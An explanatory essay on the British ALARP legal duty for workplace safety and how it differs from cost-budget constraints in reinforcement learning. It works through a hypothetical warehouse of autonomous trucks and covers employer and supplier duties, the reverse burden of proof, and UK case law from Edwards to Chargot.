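# ALARP as a legal duty on organizations and as a constraint in an AI agent's objective

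## What ALARP is, and what a cost budget in reinforcement learning is

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". British health and safety law sets this standard for organizations whose work can hurt people. They must keep reducing a risk until the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A measure is anything the organization could do about the risk, from fitting a guard rail to not running the machine at all.

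The term "cost budget" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error on numerical feedback. It is a limit that engineers set on the total harm or danger the system may cause while doing its task, as measured by a formula they write. People who train AI agents (systems that choose and carry out actions with little supervision) sometimes treat ALARP as if it were such a limit, a number to write into the agent's objective.

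### The standard and its two names

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the main law on safety at work in Great Britain, requires every employer to ensure its employees' health, safety and welfare at work "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Statutes and regulations mostly use that wording, while risk specialists mostly write ALARP. The national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells its inspectors that the two phrases "call for the same set of tests", except that anyone bringing legal proceedings must use whichever phrase the legislation contains. A government text for the nuclear industry, *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, also treats them as equivalent. Some engineers in Australia, whose legislation borrowed the SFAIRP wording, hold that they are different tests, but in British practice the choice of phrase makes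 little difference.

"Reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for new staff, describes the core of the idea as weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. Risk here means how likely something is to do harm and how bad the harm would be. The comparison is weighted in favor of safety. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 mining case, a duty holder (the person or organization that owes the duty) may refuse a measure only if the trouble, time and money it requires are grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

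A risk that is ALARP is not zero, and HSE tells its staff to expect harm sometimes even where the duty holder has done everything reasonably practicable. The standard does not require every conceivable safeguard, or whatever the most careful firm in the industry does. HSE's introduction says there is "no simple formula" for computing what is ALARP.

That last point comes partly from the way Parliament wrote the Act. As HSE explains, the general duties set out what duty holders must achieve and let them decide how. Some dangerous work is an exception, because the law sets specific requirements or requires HSE's consent before the work begins. But in most workplaces, nobody gives the employer a target figure. HSE does have figures, and much of the confusion starts with them.

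### The three regions

In 1988 HSE published the method it used for judging risks at nuclear power stations. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the method to every kind of hazard under the Act. It includes a diagram of a triangle in which the risk from an activity rises from bottom to top. Two lines divide the triangle into three regions. For risks of death, HSE gives each line a figure for the yearly risk to one individual.

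| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | How HSE treats an activity there |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | Rules it out whatever its benefits, unless changes can bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable, if ALARP | Between those figures and 1 in a million | Expects a proper assessment, risks as low as reasonably practicable, and periodic review |
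| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million, for workers and public alike | Does not usually ask for more, unless reasonably practicable measures are available |

"Tolerable" is a weaker word than "acceptable". HSE uses it for a risk that society will live with to get something, such as jobs or electricity, provided the risk is being properly controlled. HSE puts the lower line at one in a million because that is tiny compared with the background risk of dying, which is about one in a hundred per year averaged over a lifetime. The upper line for workers comes from the nuclear document, and HSE describes it as the limit of what a substantial group of workers could tolerate for a large part of a working life.

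These numbers cover only risks of death, and HSE calls them "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense". Public concern can outweigh them. HSE also treats a single accident that kills fifty people differently from fifty separate deaths. It has a separate criterion for major industrial sites, where it regards such an accident as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in five thousand per year.

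The upper limits also "rarely bite". In Britain in 1999/2000, the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, which included offshore oil and gas. If the duty were only to stay below 1 in 1,000, the average construction firm that year would have met it with a death rate about a twentieth of the limit, and would have had no duty to reduce the risk further.

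The duty applies in every region of the triangle. The Act's general duty contains no regions or figures. The triangle is HSE's guide to its own decisions about what to regulate and how hard to press, and HSE now states that the framework "is not guidance for dutyholders", although some industry bodies have adapted it for their own use. A risk in the middle region is not automatically ALARP, so the duty holder still has to ask what else it could do. In the bottom region, HSE may well leave a firm alone, but the firm must still take any reasonably practicable measure.

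Between 1994/5 and 1998/9, for example, the public's yearly risk of death from domestic gas (fire, explosion or carbon monoxide) was 1 in 1,510,000, which is inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some of those deaths happened in rented homes whose landlords had avoided the cost of simple safety checks. HSE's explanation is that public concern overrode the average. The average is also little help in telling whether a particular landlord has skipped a cheap precaution.

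In June 2025 HSE announced that it was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

### Reward, cost and the budget

In reinforcement learning, an agent works in steps. At step *t* it receives a description of its situation, the state *s*ₜ, and takes an action *a*ₜ from its action set, the actions available to it. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, written π. It is now usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. The action changes the situation, usually with some chance involved, and the next step begins. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, this is called a Markov decision process.

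Training needs a score. After every step the agent receives a reward, a number *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) that engineers have defined to be high when the agent does what they want. Training then adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible on average. Engineers could put danger into the same number, as a penalty, but somebody would then have to decide in advance how much useful work one near miss is worth. The constrained version avoids that decision, at least on paper. It keeps danger in a separate number, the cost signal *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and limits its total:

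> maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ]
>
> subject to: E[ Σ γᵗ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ] ≤ *d*

The aim is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below *d*, the cost budget. This problem is called a constrained Markov decision process. The sign Σ adds up the steps. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. For a task with a fixed end, such as a single shift, engineers can set γ to 1 so that every step counts equally. E stands for the expected value, the average over all the ways a run might go. Because the limit applies to an average, it allows a single very bad run if enough other runs come in low.

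Training searches only over the policy π. People choose the reward, the cost signal, the budget and the action set beforehand, and changing any of them gives a different problem, quite possibly with a different best policy. Many training algorithms do reintroduce a penalty weight on danger, the Lagrange multiplier, but they adjust it during training so that the policy ends up near the limit.

The word "cost" can mislead readers who move between the two fields. In an ALARP decision, the cost is the money, time and trouble the duty holder gives up to make people safer, so a high cost is a reason for refusing a measure. In a constrained decision process, the cost is a number that represents danger, so a high cost is a sign that the agent is doing something dangerous.

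The units also differ. HSE's figures are chances of death per person per year, and HSE expects a duty holder to assess the risk to a hypothetical person, for instance whoever is most exposed to the hazard. The budget *d* is in the units of the cost signal. If the signal counts close approaches between a machine and a person, then *d* is a number of close approaches, added up over everybody nearby. Converting that number into one worker's yearly chance of death requires a separate model, which training does not supply, of how often a close approach is fatal and who is usually nearby.

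### A limit and a duty

The confusion is between ALARP, a duty that an organization owes to the people its work puts at risk, and a cost budget, a number that engineers train a policy to stay within.

The confusion is understandable, because British safety regulation does contain limits that resemble *d*, including the line at the top of HSE's triangle. HSE traces that line to an "equity-based" criterion, which holds that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this tends to become a limit on the risk that anyone may be exposed to. But HSE adopted that criterion together with two others. One compares the cost of each further measure with the harm it would prevent, and predominates in the middle and lower regions. The other is based on the state of the art in control technology and plays a supporting part throughout. HSE combined the three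 because each works badly when regulators apply it everywhere.

Under the rules on hazardous substances, as HSE described them in 2001, regulators set a maximum exposure limit for some substances that had serious effects and no identifiable safe level. Employers had to keep workers' exposure through the air below that limit, and then reduce it as far below the limit as was reasonably practicable. An employer just under the limit would still have failed the second requirement if a cheap extractor fan could have reduced exposure further.

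### The warehouse

An invented warehouse in Britain illustrates both ideas. Fifty people work there, mostly on foot, collecting goods from the shelves. Autonomous trucks carry pallets between the racks and the loading bays in the same aisles. The employer runs the trucks, and another firm trained the policy that drives them and supplied it ready for use.

The policy can only speed up, slow down, stop, steer or take another route. The reward goes up when a pallet arrives. The cost signal goes up when a truck passes too close to a person too fast, and much more if it hits one. The supplier chose a budget *d* for the expected total of that signal over a shift and trained the policy until it stayed within the budget in simulation.

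The employer could make the aisles safer in many ways that are not in the policy's action set. It could paint separate walkways, put up barriers, move the pallets at night when fewer people are about, or buy fewer trucks or none. The policy cannot choose any of these, however long it is trained.

The Act applies to this warehouse as it does to any other. The general duty covers plant and "systems of work", which here include the trucks and the way people work around them. HSE has stated that any use of AI that affects health and safety at work requires a risk assessment and controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and that these should also address cyber security threats. The local council would probably inspect the warehouse, since HSE generally leaves warehousing to local authorities. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for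 Work and Pensions* confirms that the Act's requirements on those who design or supply articles for use at work apply to machine learning software, and that the supplier is responsible for developing tests good enough to demonstrate that its product is safe.

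## Who owes the duty, and who has to prove it was met

The employer who runs the warehouse and the firm that trained the policy controlling the trucks each owe duties under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. The duties overlap, and neither firm can meet its own by pointing to the other. Directors and managers of both firms can also be prosecuted, but the Act places no duty on the policy itself.

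### The duties in the Act

The general duties most relevant to the warehouse are these:

| Section | Who owes the duty | What the duty is | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Every employer | To ensure its own employees' health, safety and welfare at work | The employer owes it to the staff on its payroll |
| 3 | Every employer, and self-employed people in certain kinds of business | To run the business without exposing anyone else to risks to their health or safety | The employer owes it to visiting lorry drivers, and to workers whom an agency employs |
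| 6 | Anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work | To make the article safe when people at work are using it | The truck maker owes it, and so, in the government's view, does the firm that supplied the policy |
| 7 | Every employee | To take reasonable care of themselves and of others their work affects | Each picker and supervisor owes it |

The words "so far as is reasonably practicable" qualify the duties in sections 2, 3 and 6. Section 7 instead requires employees to take reasonable care.

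Besides plant and systems of work, the employer's duty under section 2 includes the handling and transport of goods, the state of the building, and the information, instruction, training and supervision that employees need. An employer that bought excellent trucks but never told the pickers how the trucks behave at a blind corner could still be in breach.

According to HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA*, section 3 applies only if the risk arises from the way the duty holder conducts its "undertaking", meaning its business. Whether the duty holder controls the place and conditions of work is very important in deciding this, but not always decisive.

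The supplier has more duties under section 6 of the Act. It must do whatever testing is necessary to make the article safe, tell the customer what use it designed or tested the article for, and send new information if it later learns of a serious risk. Designers and manufacturers must also do any research needed to discover risks, and then remove or minimise them so far as is reasonably practicable.

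Section 6 covers only matters within the supplier's control. The supplier can also pass part of the duty to its customer. If the warehouse employer promised in writing to keep pedestrians out of the truck aisles, and that was enough to make the trucks safe, the promise would relieve the supplier of the design duty to whatever extent was reasonable. Importers can pass on less of the duty, because they also answer for what a foreign designer or manufacturer did.

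A prosecutor might use a law other than section 6. HSE explains that section 6 applies where more specific product safety law does not, and such law often covers new machinery. No court has decided whether a trained policy sold separately from the truck is an "article", although the government's answer to Parliament implies that it can be.

Failing in any of these duties is a crime under section 33. When a company commits the crime, section 37 makes a director, manager or similar officer guilty too if the offence happened with that person's consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. HSE tells its inspectors to look at a person's authority in the company, whatever their job title. In *R v Boal*, a fire safety case, an appeal court set aside the convictions of a bookshop manager who ran the shop from day to day but did not govern the company.

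An officer can be guilty of neglect without knowing the facts if they ought to have known them. HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers* points out that directors cannot escape a charge of neglect by arranging the business so that they stay ignorant. A warehouse director who approved the trucks without asking how many close approaches the budget *d* allowed would have a weak defence.

### The burden of proof

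In an ordinary criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove every part of the offence. But where a duty carries the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", section 40 of the Act requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

The prosecution must therefore first make the jury sure that the employer did not ensure people's safety. If it succeeds, the employer must persuade the jury that it did everything reasonably practicable, but it only has to show that this is more likely than not. A trial judge directed a jury along these lines in a case about a leaking gas cooker, and the Court of Appeal approved of the direction's clarity in *Nelson Group Services, R v* (1998).

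Lawyers call this a legal burden. An accused with an evidential burden only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it. *Don't mention rights* (2008), a blog post on criminal law, discusses the distinction and quotes Lord Hope's holding, in the leading judgment in *R v Chargot*, that section 40 "imposes a reverse burden of proof on the employer".

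A reverse burden appears to conflict with the presumption of innocence. The defendants in *Chargot* argued that it breached Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects that presumption. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the burden was proportionate. Casemine's summary of the judgment, *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*, lists an earlier case that had justified a reverse burden for people who carry on a regulated trade. Employers are in a similar position, since they choose to run the business and know far more than a prosecutor about how they run it.

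The objection reached Parliament soon after the Act passed. In a written question of February 1975, the MP Trevor Skeet asked the government to put the burden of proof on the prosecution (Hansard, 1975). Harold Walker, a junior employment minister, refused, saying that the section was there "to put beyond doubt" who had to prove the point. He added that defendants "will already have considered as part of their statutory duty" what means of protecting people were practicable.

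Walker argued that section 40 requires nothing new from an employer that has done its duty, because that employer considered its options before anything went wrong and can present its reasoning in court. The argument is sound for an employer that kept good records, but one that took every sensible precaution and wrote nothing down would have a harder time at trial than Walker suggested.

In the warehouse, the employer would have to prove that nothing else it could have done was reasonably practicable. A training log can show that the policy stayed within *d*, but it doesn't cover alternatives such as installing barriers or moving the pallets at night. The employer would still have to explain why it had rejected those.

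### Risk without an accident

The prosecution does not have to prove that anybody was hurt. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the museum had failed to maintain its air conditioning cooling towers properly, so legionella bacteria might have reached people in the street. The Court of Appeal rejected the museum's argument that the prosecution had to show that the bacteria had escaped and endangered the public. It held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, which the museum had created.

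*R v Chargot* (2008) went further, although it involved a death. In January 2003, Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck on a construction site when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw it happen. According to CMS's *R v Chargot*, investigators never established the precise cause. A jury convicted his employer, the principal contractor on the site, and a director of both companies.

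The Lords rejected the defendants' argument that the prosecution had to identify what exactly they had done wrong. The London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA) reports in *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors (2008)* (2008) that the prosecution only had to prove that the employer had not achieved the result described in section 2 or 3. It did not have to prove specific breaches, but it had to do more than assert that a bad state of affairs existed, because defendants are entitled to fair notice of the case against them. Once the prosecution had proved the lack of safety, the employer had to show that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

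The risk does have to be real. In *R v Porter*, also in 2008, a headmaster had been convicted under section 3 after a young pupil fell on outdoor steps at playtime and died. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the prosecution had to prove a risk that was more than hypothetical or fanciful. Steps are part of everyday life, and the Act does not require a school to remove them.

Vehicles moving among pedestrians are well above that threshold. The law firm Brabners describes a metal recycling company where an inspector on a routine visit saw trucks reversing next to pedestrians with no barriers between them. Nobody had been hurt, but the company pleaded guilty under section 2 and paid a fine of £650,000. It had already identified the danger but had not done what was reasonably practicable about it.

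That case gives reason to doubt that a cost budget protects the warehouse employer. The cost signal measures close passes, so its log records people being exposed to risk, and a budget above zero shows that the supplier expected some of that risk. Both would probably help the prosecution with its part of the case. The employer could use the same figures to argue that it had reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable, but would then have to explain why the budget *d* was not lower.

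### Handing over the work

Employers were trying to pass on responsibility for safety long before the Act. In *Wilsons and Clyde Coal Co Ltd v English* (1937), a miner, Mr English, was on his way out of a Scottish colliery when haulage machinery started up and crushed him against the side of the road. The colliery company had left the system of work to a manager. The House of Lords held unanimously that the company remained responsible for providing a safe system, whoever it had appointed to do the job. Lawyers call this a non-delegable duty, although the employer may still delegate the task itself.

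*Wilsons* was a civil claim for damages, but the courts reached a similar result when interpreting the Act's criminal duties. In *Regina v Swan Hunter Shipbuilders Ltd* (1982), eight men died in a fire on a ship under construction after a worker from another firm left an oxygen supply running. The Court of Appeal held that section 2 required the shipbuilder to take reasonably practicable steps to protect its own employees from what contractors did, which could include giving safety instructions to the contractors' workers.

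*R v Associated Octel* (1996) dealt with the reverse situation, where the injured man worked for the contractor. Octel ran a chemical plant at Ellesmere Port and had hired a specialist firm to repair a tank lining during the annual shutdown. One of the firm's employees, Mr Cuthbert, was cleaning the lining with acetone from an old paint bucket when his light bulb broke and ignited the vapor. The flash fire burned him badly.

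Octel argued that it had no right to control how an independent contractor worked, so the accident did not come from the way Octel ran its own business. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1996), Lord Hoffmann thought that Octel had confused vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for somebody else's wrongdoing, with section 3, which places a duty on the employer itself concerning how it conducts its own undertaking. Having the tank repaired was part of running a chemical plant, so Octel had to insist on whatever conditions were needed to avoid the risk and were reasonably practicable.

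Under Octel's system, contractors had to fill in a form for each job, and Octel's engineers would decide what precautions the job needed. But the prosecution produced evidence that Octel had operated the system perfunctorily. Mr Cuthbert had protective clothing and a mask but no safe lamp, closed container or forced ventilation.

Hiring a supplier to train a policy is a similar arrangement. Moving pallets is part of running a warehouse, whether a driver or a neural network steers the truck. The employer cannot defend itself just by saying that somebody else chose *d*. If it accepted the supplier's test report without reading it, its position would look much like Octel's.

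### A truck hits a worker

Suppose a truck comes round the end of a rack and breaks a picker's leg. The hardware was working, and in simulation the policy had stayed within its budget. The picker is an employee, so section 2 applies, and the injury is strong evidence of risk. The argument would be about what more the employer could have done.

The employer's defence would depend partly on whether the court treated the policy's error like a careless employee's lapse, a contractor's act, or a defect in plant. No British court has decided this, so what follows is reasoning from older cases.

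The employer would probably want to compare the policy to a careless employee, because of *Nelson*. Nelson Group Services employed between 800 and 900 fitters to install and service gas appliances. In one house, its fitters left a new cooker connected to a leaking joint. In another, a fitter removed a gas fire and did not cap the pipe properly. These fitters had done the job badly, but the prosecution accepted that they had the right training, certificates, instructions and equipment.

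The Court of Appeal held that the fitter's negligence alone did not make the company guilty under section 3. As LCCSA's *R v Nelson Group Services (Maintenance) Ltd (1998)* (1998) summarises the ruling, an employer can still prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. It can do so by showing that the worker had the necessary skill and instruction, a safe system to follow, adequate supervision and safe equipment.

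The government tried to close this route in 1999 with a regulation that denied employers a defence based on an employee's "act or default", but the attempt failed in *R v HTM* (2006). Two employees of a traffic management company had died when equipment they were moving touched overhead power cables, and the company wanted to show that it had trained and instructed them properly. According to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act*, the Court of Appeal allowed this because it treated "so far as is reasonably practicable" as part of the duty itself, so the company's argument was not strictly a defence and the regulation did not bar it. CMS expected the ruling to change few outcomes, since prosecutors can usually show that management failed before the employee did.

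On this reading, the warehouse employer would try to prove the machine equivalent of good training and supervision. Test results might stand in for a fitter's certificate, and speed limits and no-go zones for instructions. The supervisor would be a person watching the trucks from a control room.

But this is a poor comparison. A trained fitter who skips a pressure test has departed from his employer's instructions, whereas the truck's policy did what its training produced. Every truck in the building runs the same policy, so another truck in the same position would probably do the same. That looks more like a fault in the system of work than a lapse within a safe one.

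The fitters in *Nelson* also had their own legal duties. The gas regulations applied directly to whoever did the work, and section 7 applies to every employee. HSE's *Proceeding against employees HSWA s7* gives inspectors guidance on prosecuting workers who breach section 7. If a court excused the employer because the policy had been "careless", there would be no careless person to prosecute instead. The supplier might still be liable under section 6, but it could defend itself if the accident was caused by something outside its control, such as the layout of the aisles.

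A contractor's act would be a better comparison if the supplier still ran the trucks, such as by monitoring them remotely and changing the policy every week. Following *Octel*, the employer would have to prove that it had demanded every reasonably practicable condition and had checked that the supplier kept to them. Those conditions might include announcing each update in advance, testing it in a closed aisle and restoring the old version on request. The jury would decide, as a question of fact, whether the supplier's remote updates were part of the employer's undertaking. In the warehouse as described, however, the supplier delivered a finished product and left, so the court has no contractor's act to examine.

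On the plainest reading, the truck is plant, which section 2 expressly covers, and the policy is a component of the truck. The employer would have to prove that it could not reasonably have chosen a safer truck, tested this one better in its own aisles, separated it from people or taken it out of service. It could cite the supplier's tests in its case, but the provision that lets one firm rely on another's testing, when that is reasonable, applies only to the duties in section 6.

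"Defect" may be the wrong word for a policy that injures somebody while staying within its average budget, because the policy, unlike a truck with a failed brake, may be working exactly as its designers intended. This would not help the employer, because section 2 requires plant to be safe, not merely to meet its specification.

Of the three readings, this one fits the words of the Act best, and it also fits the regulator's approach. HSE considers that the Act applies to any technology, including AI at work, because it sets goals. In its view, this area of law rests mainly on the idea that whoever creates a risk is in the best position to control it. HSE is also a market surveillance authority for workplace machinery, so it polices the design and supply of products that contain AI as well as their use.

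HSE's position is a regulator's view of the law and would not bind a court. HSE also accepts that the practical standards are unfinished. It is contributing to benchmarks and international standards for AI, and hopes for a point where AI risk "is no longer novel" and firms manage it like any other. Until then, an employer would have less settled practice to rely on in defending its trucks than in defending a forklift.

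### Whether an AI system could owe the duty

An AI agent could not owe the duty under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 as it stands. Sections 2 and 3 place duties on employers and the self-employed. Section 7 places duties on employees, whom the Act defines as individuals who work under a contract of employment. Section 33 makes it an offence for a "person" to breach these duties, and in British legislation that word includes companies but not software. Parliament could change this, as the law once came to recognize companies as persons.

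O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that the law should place duties directly on some AI agents. They mean agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, not narrow systems such as a policy that steers a pallet truck. They worry that such an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that one built only to be loyal would do them whenever its principal (the person or organization it works for) wanted. They propose that in high-stakes settings, such as government, developers should design agents to refuse illegal instructions.

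O'Keefe and colleagues argue that placing a legal duty on an AI agent has become technically realistic. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few rules into code, whereas current models can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that such a duty would be a significant change in legal thinking, but they compare it to the invention of corporate personhood. Under their scheme, an agent could have duties without having rights.

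This case is strongest for principals whom the threat of punishment does not deter. Courts cannot reach some of them, and others may expect not to be caught. Human employees can refuse an unlawful order, and an organization that replaces them with obedient software loses that check. An agent that refused such orders would restore some of it.

The duty could serve as a design standard even though an AI system cannot be punished by a fine or imprisonment. A government could refuse to buy or license agents that fail to meet the standard, and penalise the firms that deploy them anyway.

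A more serious difficulty, at least for ALARP, is that an agent can refuse an illegal order by declining to act, whereas Section 2 requires an employer to find further measures and pay for them. An agent with no budget and no authority over the building cannot put up a barrier, however well it understands the statute. It could recommend one, but a person would have to decide whether to install it.

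Adding a duty-bearer could also weaken the existing duty in practice. In principle it takes nothing away from the duties of others, and section 7 has always operated alongside section 2, but *Nelson* shows how the employer might use it. If the law gave the warehouse policy its own duty of care, the employer could more easily present the collision as the policy's breach and itself as the blameless employer of a well-trained worker. Parliament could legislate against that argument, but the 1999 regulation was meant to block it for human employees and, after *HTM*, it did not.

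*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) discusses American law, where liability in areas such as defamation and copyright can depend on intent. Current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so harm caused through AI might escape liability under such rules. Ayres and Balkin propose judging the programs by objective standards, such as reasonable care. In practice, this means holding the people and organizations that design, deploy and use the programs to those standards, including a requirement to reduce risk by a reasonable amount.

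Under British health and safety law after *Chargot*, prosecuting a company under section 2 or 3 does not depend on what anybody intended. The duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable is an objective standard, so nobody has to decide whether the truck intended to hit the picker, or whether it can intend anything.

O'Keefe and colleagues' argument about undeterred principals is also an objection to relying on organizations alone. Liability comes after the harm, and it works poorly on an organization that is bankrupt, abroad or immune. The Act partly avoids this problem because an inspector can prosecute an organization over a risk before anybody is hurt, as happened to the metal recycling company, but only if the inspector finds the risk in time.

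Several organizations may also share the work of building and running one system, and each can blame the rest. Under the Act their duties overlap, so the warehouse employer and the supplier could both be guilty over the same truck. But section 6 covers only matters within the supplier's control. An employer that cannot inspect the policy and a supplier that cannot see the warehouse might each prove that it had done all it reasonably could, while risks that neither could assess alone went unmanaged. A court might well reply that sharing information was itself reasonably practicable, since *Swan Hunter* required a shipbuilder to share information and section 6 requires suppliers to inform their customers.

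Ayres and Balkin's approach better fits the duty in the Act, because the organization has the money and authority to take further measures. An employer could still use the refusal that O'Keefe and colleagues want as one of those measures. A truck or scheduling agent that refuses an instruction to run with its sensors switched off is safer than one that obeys, and an employer that could have added that feature cheaply would have to explain to a jury why it didn't.

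## What "reasonably practicable" compares

The 1974 Act does not define "reasonably practicable". Courts and regulators take its meaning mainly from *Edwards*, the 1949 mining case. HSE has since built a detailed method on that decision, although parts of the method go beyond what the courts have decided.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman (a miner who fits wooden supports), was walking along a road inside a colliery when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The side had broken away at a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery surface in the rock, in this case a fossilised tree. The trial judge found that nobody could have detected the slant by inspection.

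*The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing* (Gilles, 2002) describes the arguments on each side. The claim relied on the Coal Mines Act 1911, which required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who had not done so could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable. The claimant's lawyers argued that the National Coal Board, which owned the mine, should have timbered the whole road. The Board replied that a hidden defect might be anywhere, so it would have to line every road in every mine.

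The trial judge agreed with the Board, but the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed his decision. Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a computation in which the owner has to weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it. The owner has a defence if the two are grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, "the less will be the weight to be given to the factor of cost".

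The judges were building on *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938), in which a worker put his hand into a machine while an engineer had the guard off to repair it. Lord Atkin thought any other protection would have been disproportionate, because the machine was exposed for only a few minutes. The trial judge had reached the opposite conclusion, because a couple of trestles or planks would have kept people away. Lord Atkin emphasized the small risk and the trial judge the cheap precaution, but neither tried to measure the risk or the cost.

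The Board lost *Edwards* because it had almost no evidence about either the risk or the sacrifice needed to avert it. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the British advice organization CASCAIDr, the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this road, although more than half of the roads already had supports.

The judges also disagreed about how much of the Board's property to include in the comparison. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where Mr Edwards died, which was 400 yards long and already timbered for about half its length. Tucker looked mainly at that road too, but he would have listened to evidence that the Board, which had taken over the mines less than a year earlier, was securing its roads in order of priority. Asquith thought the comparison should cover all the roads, since nobody could predict where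 a glassy slant would be. The claimant's lawyers answered the Board with the good point that a court that counts the cost of timbering every road must also count every miner the timber would protect.

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the railway safety regulator, now takes the narrow view. Under its guidance for inspectors, *Assessing whether risks on Britain’s railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2022), a firm must judge the cost for the individual activity or piece of equipment. It cannot argue that a cheap guard costs too much by multiplying the price by the number of machines it owns.

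### Whether the disproportion has to be gross

Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor writing for a health and safety magazine, argue that the word "gross" has a weak legal basis. They say Asquith did not need it to decide *Edwards* because the Board had offered so little evidence. They also point out that the 1911 Act, which applied in *Edwards*, was worded differently from the 1974 Act. It stated the duty to secure the road without qualification. The judges, they think, were reluctant to weaken that duty and so set a high threshold.

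They are right that the wording differed, but they treat the qualification as something the court implied. Section 102(8) of the 1911 Act contained it as a separate defence, as CASCAIDr notes. The 1974 Act makes it part of the duty, but the organization bears the burden of proof under both Acts.

Later cases give Elliott and Appleby better support. *Marshall v Gotham* (1954) also concerned a fallen mine roof. ICLR's *Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954) records a duty to make the roof secure "so far as may be reasonably practicable", close to the modern wording. None of the judges used the phrase "gross disproportion". Lord Oaksey asked only whether the time, trouble and expense were disproportionate to the risk.

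The question came up again in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, in which workers claimed that factory noise had damaged their hearing. The UK Supreme Court (2011) decided for the employers by three to two. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* summarises the result as requiring a disproportion that "need not be gross".

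*Baker* does not settle the question, because it was a claim for damages under the Factories Act 1961. When the Court of Appeal applied it to prosecutions under the 1974 Act later in 2011, it relied on *Baker* mainly for whether a risk was foreseeable, and did not choose between the two thresholds. HSE and ORR still use gross disproportion. An employer that planned on the lower threshold might eventually win, but probably only after an enforcement notice or a trial, and then an appeal.

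Elliott and Appleby also argue that a criminal conviction should require a worse lapse than civil liability, so employers should have to spend less to avoid conviction than to avoid paying damages. They argue this because the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. But section 40 puts the burden of proof for this point on the employer, so the argument does not fit the offence they are discussing.

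### How HSE applies the test

HSE tells its inspectors to expect a comparison that runs roughly as follows:

1. The duty holder starts from the present situation. If the plant does not exist yet, it starts from an option that is known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice.
2. It identifies the further measures it could take.
3. For each measure, it estimates the risk the measure would remove and the sacrifice it would require.
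4. It may refuse a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.
5. Among the options that are left, it adopts the one, or the combination, with the lowest residual risk, meaning the risk that remains afterwards.

HSE says that if two measures are both reasonably practicable, the law does not allow the duty holder to choose the slightly less safe one, even if it is much cheaper. This goes against ordinary business habits.

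The effort put into the comparison should match the risk. A small firm with everyday hazards can make it without calculations, whereas a chemical plant needs numbers. HSE expects duty holders to consider only hazards that could foreseeably cause harm, but to consider them together, because assessing one truck in one aisle for one hour would make almost any risk look trivial.

The warehouse employer could count the price of barriers, their installation and maintenance, and any work lost because the trucks had to take longer routes. It could count only what was necessary for the measure to work. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* excludes "gold plating" and costs that fall on other people. The employer could not count the cost of a special closure if it could fit the barriers during a planned one. Delayed production also does not count as lost production. When an oil company stops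 a platform for safety work, the oil stays in the ground, so the company may count interest and some running costs but not the value of the oil.

The employer also has to subtract any savings, such as those from rack damage that barriers would prevent, from the cost of the measure. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for its major hazards division, calls the result the net sacrifice.

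One possible measure is to give up the activity. HSE accepts that a design may be so essential to a business that inspectors could not reject it without preventing the business. The question is then how to make the design as safe as is reasonably practicable. But HSE expects such cases to be rare. The warehouse business could store and move goods with trucks that people drive.

### Ability to pay, good practice and other people's risk

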